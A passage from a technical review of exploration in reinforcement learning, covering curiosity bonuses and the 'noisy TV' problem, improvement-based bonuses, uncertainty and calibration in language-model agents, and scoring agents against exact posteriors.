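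On the 57 Atari games, with five runs each, an agent with VAPOR-lite matched the best median score of an otherwise identical agent without it in about half as many frames. It matched the best median score of an agent with a fixed entropy bonus in about two thirds as many. Tarbouriech and colleagues attribute this to deeper exploration. Atari scores can't confirm that, because they also depend on everything else that affects learning speed.

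The usual DeepSea grid contains no randomness, so a bonus for total uncertainty would work as well there as a bonus for ignorance alone. An agent biased toward the right-hand button would solve it immediately, so Osband and colleagues randomly assign what the two buttons do on each square. Ma and Lee's noisy variant comes closer to testing the distinction, but the direct way is to add noise on purpose.

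### A television that shows noise

When rewards are rare, designers often give the agent a bonus for curiosity. In the simplest version, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, the agent learns to predict what it will see next and receives a bonus equal to the size of its error. This has the same flaw as replaying records by their prediction error, because the agent mispredicts the sealed arm only once but keeps making errors on the coin arm.

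In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested this problem in a simulated maze. They put a television on a wall and gave the agent an action that changed the channel to a random picture. The agent then learned to reach the goal much more slowly, although the route was the same. Researchers have since called any source of randomness that traps a curious agent a "noisy TV".

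Some methods estimate the noise and subtract it from the prediction error. Others replace the error with the disagreement among an ensemble of models, which falls as the models learn to predict the average picture. In random network distillation (RND), the agent instead predicts the output of a fixed random network applied to what it sees. This output is deterministic for a given input, so the agent learns to predict it for familiar observations. But the error is still large for pictures the agent has never seen, and a noisy TV shows a new picture every time.

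Schmidhuber also proposed, in 1991, to reward improvement in place of error. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, develop this idea. Their agent updates its prediction model at intervals, and a second network learns how large the error of the previous version tended to be for each observation and action. The bonus is

$$r_t = g(o_t,a_t) - \log \text{error}_t,$$

where $g$ is the expected log error of the old model and $\text{error}_t$ is the mean squared error of the current one. On noise the two are equal on average, so the bonus vanishes without any estimate of the noise itself. Hou and colleagues prove that, under an assumption of normally distributed noise, the idealized bonus is zero exactly when the model has gained no information. They also show why $g$ has to be an average. If the comparison uses a single earlier model, the bonus can be negative even when the agent has learned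 something. In tests with noisy images of digits, a 3D maze and Atari games, the bonus settled faster than those of earlier methods, and the agent explored more of the maze and scored higher on Atari.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from the model's total improvement on everything the agent has seen. Recomputing the error on all past records after each update would take a lot of computation, but when the changes are added up over the whole of training, the intermediate errors cancel. Each visit then contributes the model's error at the time minus the error that will remain at the end of training, a difference of about zero for pure noise. The agent can't know the final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to predict it from the errors that remain after each update. Estimating how hard something is to predict turns out to be easier than predicting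 it. In their experiment, the critic's estimate for noisy squares came within 5% of the true value after 400 steps, about 1% of the training.

The experiment used a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Each square in the left half always showed the same picture of 200 black or white pixels, and each square in the right half showed fresh random pixels on every visit. The agent started on the border and had 35,000 steps. Bhaskara and Wang then measured how well the agent's model predicted the learnable pictures. Guessing grey for every pixel would give an error of about 7.07.

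| What the agent gets a bonus for | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Fall in error after one update | 2.94 |
| Rarely visited squares | 5.59 |
| RND, given the position | 2.22 |
| RND, given the picture | 6.84 |
| Error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Error minus the true noise | 1.74 |

The agent with a bonus for raw error spent almost all its time in front of the noise and learned practically nothing else. The agent with the critic spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 95% for an agent that knew the true noise level.

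Random moves beat four of the seven kinds of bonus. The grid has no obstacles, so an agent that wanders about will cover much of the learnable half anyway. An agent with no notion of uncertainty isn't drawn to a television either, so ignoring the noise isn't enough to pass the test. The agent must also seek out the rest of the grid, and its score for doing so is only informative next to the random baseline. Bhaskara and Wang compared only methods with a single prediction model, which leaves out ensembles, the most obvious competitor. They have not yet tried the method on anything larger than the grid.

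The two kinds of improvement bonus share a weakness, because they treat whatever the model can't learn as noise. Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge that, with a network of limited size, this includes structure a bigger network could have learned, and they consider it sensible to avoid that too. But these bonuses can miss a lot of learning, as with the earlier coin whose tosses come from a generator with 4.3 billion possible seeds. After 20 tosses, an agent that knows the program has ruled out all but about 4,000 seeds, but roughly half of those predict heads for the next toss. Its prediction error hasn't improved, so a bonus for progress would be zero, though the agent has collected 20 of the 32 bits it needs.

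### Language models as agents

Language models now work as agents that plan, call tools and search for information over many steps. Their uncertainty is hard to split, for a reason that the information-theoretic version of the split makes plain. For a forecast of an outcome $y$ that depends on unknown parameters $\theta$,

$$\text{total entropy} = \text{average entropy given } \theta + \text{information that } y \text{ gives about } \theta.$$

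The formula gives 1 = 1 + 0 bits for the coin, 1 = 0 + 1 for the sealed arm, and about 1 = 0.47 + 0.53 for the noisy sealed arm. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a finished language model has only one set of parameters, so the last term is zero and the formula counts all uncertainty as randomness, even when the model simply lacks a fact. The model's internal states may still contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of uncertainty. The paper cites work in which small classifiers, reading these states, separated questions that nobody can answer from questions that a larger model could answer.

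Testing how a model behaves avoids the problem of reading its parameters. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) described bandit problems in prompts to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 and had the models choose arms without further training. They varied the model, the wording and the way the prompt presented past results. An agent whose choices follow its uncertainty should try every arm that might be best and return to the best one. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when the prompt told it to reason step by step and summarized each arm's results. In a typical failure, the model settled early and never went back to the best arm, as a greedy learner does.

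These models are old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. The design would also limit what a test of newer models could show. In the successful configuration, the model did not keep the count itself, and keeping count is most of what maintaining a belief requires in a bandit. When a model stays with the safe arm, its choices alone can't show whether it fails to recognize that the sealed arm could be better, or recognizes this but doesn't see the point of finding out.

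*Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) carries out PSRL's four-step posterior sampling procedure through separate requests to a language model, instead of leaving the planning to the model. One request turns the written record of beliefs into a specific guess about the environment, another chooses the best actions assuming the guess is true, and a third revises the record after the episode. For the three arms, the model would write "the sealed arm is full" or "the sealed arm is empty", and the agent would pull accordingly. On natural-language tasks that call for careful exploration, this did considerably better than other designs for language-model agents. It is posterior sampling only if the model writes "full" as often as the recorded beliefs imply. If the model writes "full" nine times out of ten with no evidence, the agent acts on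 a belief of 0.9, whatever belief is in its written record.

Lin and colleagues argue that two kinds of uncertainty are too few for such agents, and add three more sources.

- Tools and environments return unreliable or outdated answers.
- Errors accumulate from step to step.
- One agent passes a claim to another, which can't see how well founded it was.

The first blurs the line, they say, because a search tool's wrong answer is random to the agent, yet the agent can reduce the uncertainty by asking again. The distinction still works here if we state what the uncertainty is about. The error in a single reply is aleatoric, and the agent's ignorance of the underlying fact is epistemic. The noisy sealed arm works the same way.

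Their point about accumulation is stronger. Suppose a task has two steps that each succeed half the time, and the agent correctly gives each a confidence of one half. The task succeeds half the time if one coin decides both steps, but never if the second step succeeds only when the first fails. Multiplying the confidences gives 1/4 in both cases. Using two numbers per step, one for each kind of uncertainty, would be no better, because the task's success rate depends on how the steps are related. This is the joint-prediction test applied to an agent's own successes.

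The dependence shows up in real runs. Lin and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, do simulated household tasks with up to 50 steps, and used a built-in planner to check whether each step brought the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gives a prediction that 49% of runs get through them without a mistake, but 62% did. For all 50 steps, the prediction is 14% and the actual rate is 27%.

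At every step they also asked the agents for the probability that the whole task would succeed. The table gives the stated probability minus the actual success rate among runs that got that far.

| Model | Task | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Questions that need several searches | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | The same questions | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Household tasks | −0.12 | +0.42 |
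| Llama-3.1-8B | Household tasks | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four models were overconfident late in a run, when a warning would matter most. Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 observations because it usually finished sooner. For Qwen2.5-32B, averaging over all steps hid much of the error because the early and late errors partly cancel.

Lin and colleagues compared these statements with a forecast based only on the number of steps taken so far. On the household tasks, the step count ranked successful runs above failed ones 76% of the time for Qwen and 77% for Llama, where guessing would give 50%. The models' own statements did so 53% and 29% of the time, so Llama tended to be more confident in runs that failed. On the search questions, the statements ranked runs better than the step count did, clearly for Gemini and only slightly for Qwen2.5-32B. The evidence for long tasks comes from two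 small models and would need further tests before being applied to the strongest current ones.

None of these measurements separates ignorance from randomness. An agent that gives a 50% probability for both a coin toss and the sealed arm is perfectly calibrated on both. Correcting the numbers afterwards doesn't help. When Lin and colleagues adjusted Llama's stated probabilities to fit the observed success rates, the result was practically a constant 11%, the average over all steps. The adjusted probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated but gave no information about which runs would fail.

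The distinction still matters for what the agent should do next. If a request is ambiguous, it should ask the user, and if it lacks a fact, it should look the fact up. Two runs may be equally likely to fail, one because of a misunderstanding that a question would clear up, the other because it has already used up its steps. In the household tasks, the agents' plans recovered after a first mistake in about six cases out of ten, but fewer than one in ten of those runs succeeded. Lin and colleagues suggest estimating directly how much an intervention would improve the outcome. This is close to what Bickford Smith and colleagues propose, which is to measure uncertainty by the loss that new information would prevent.

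### Checking against an exact posterior

Every test so far measures forecasts, choices or learning speed. None measures an agent's posterior over optimal policies, which can't be inferred from behaviour. For example, four agents all start with the belief that the sealed arm is full with probability one half. Over ten pulls, the exact planner opens it first with probability 1, K-learning with 0.83, VAPOR with 0.54 and Thompson sampling with 0.5. Only Thompson sampling's frequency equals the belief, and even then a tester would need about a hundred fresh copies of the agent to estimate it to within 0.05.

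Changing the units of reward can easily identify some distributions that are mistaken for a posterior over optimal policies, since a return-weighted distribution changes and the posterior doesn't. But checking whether a distribution is accurate requires a problem small enough to solve. Masini and colleagues used such problems to measure the error of LF-IBIS, and Mikulik and colleagues used them to establish that their trained networks behaved like Bayesian agents.

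A tester who can draw environments from the prior and solve each one can also score a claimed posterior without computing the true one. The tester draws an environment, finds its best policy, and gives the agent a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that policy. On average over many environments, no distribution gets a lower penalty than the exact posterior. For the three arms, the best policy is the safe arm in half of the draws and the sealed arm in the other half.

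| First-pull distribution, read as a posterior over the best arm | Average charge in bits |
|---|---|
| Posterior over optimal policies | 1.00 |
| VAPOR | 1.01 |
| K-learning, $\beta = 5$ | 1.47 |
| Soft Q-learning, $\beta = 5$ | 1.51 |
| Exact conditioning on success, $\beta = 5$ | 2.13 |

K-learning explores far better than soft Q-learning but scores barely better here, because by design it puts too much probability on the unknown arm. A rule can therefore explore well without being an accurate posterior. For an Atari game or a language-model agent doing office work, nobody can compute the best policy, so methods can't be scored this way.
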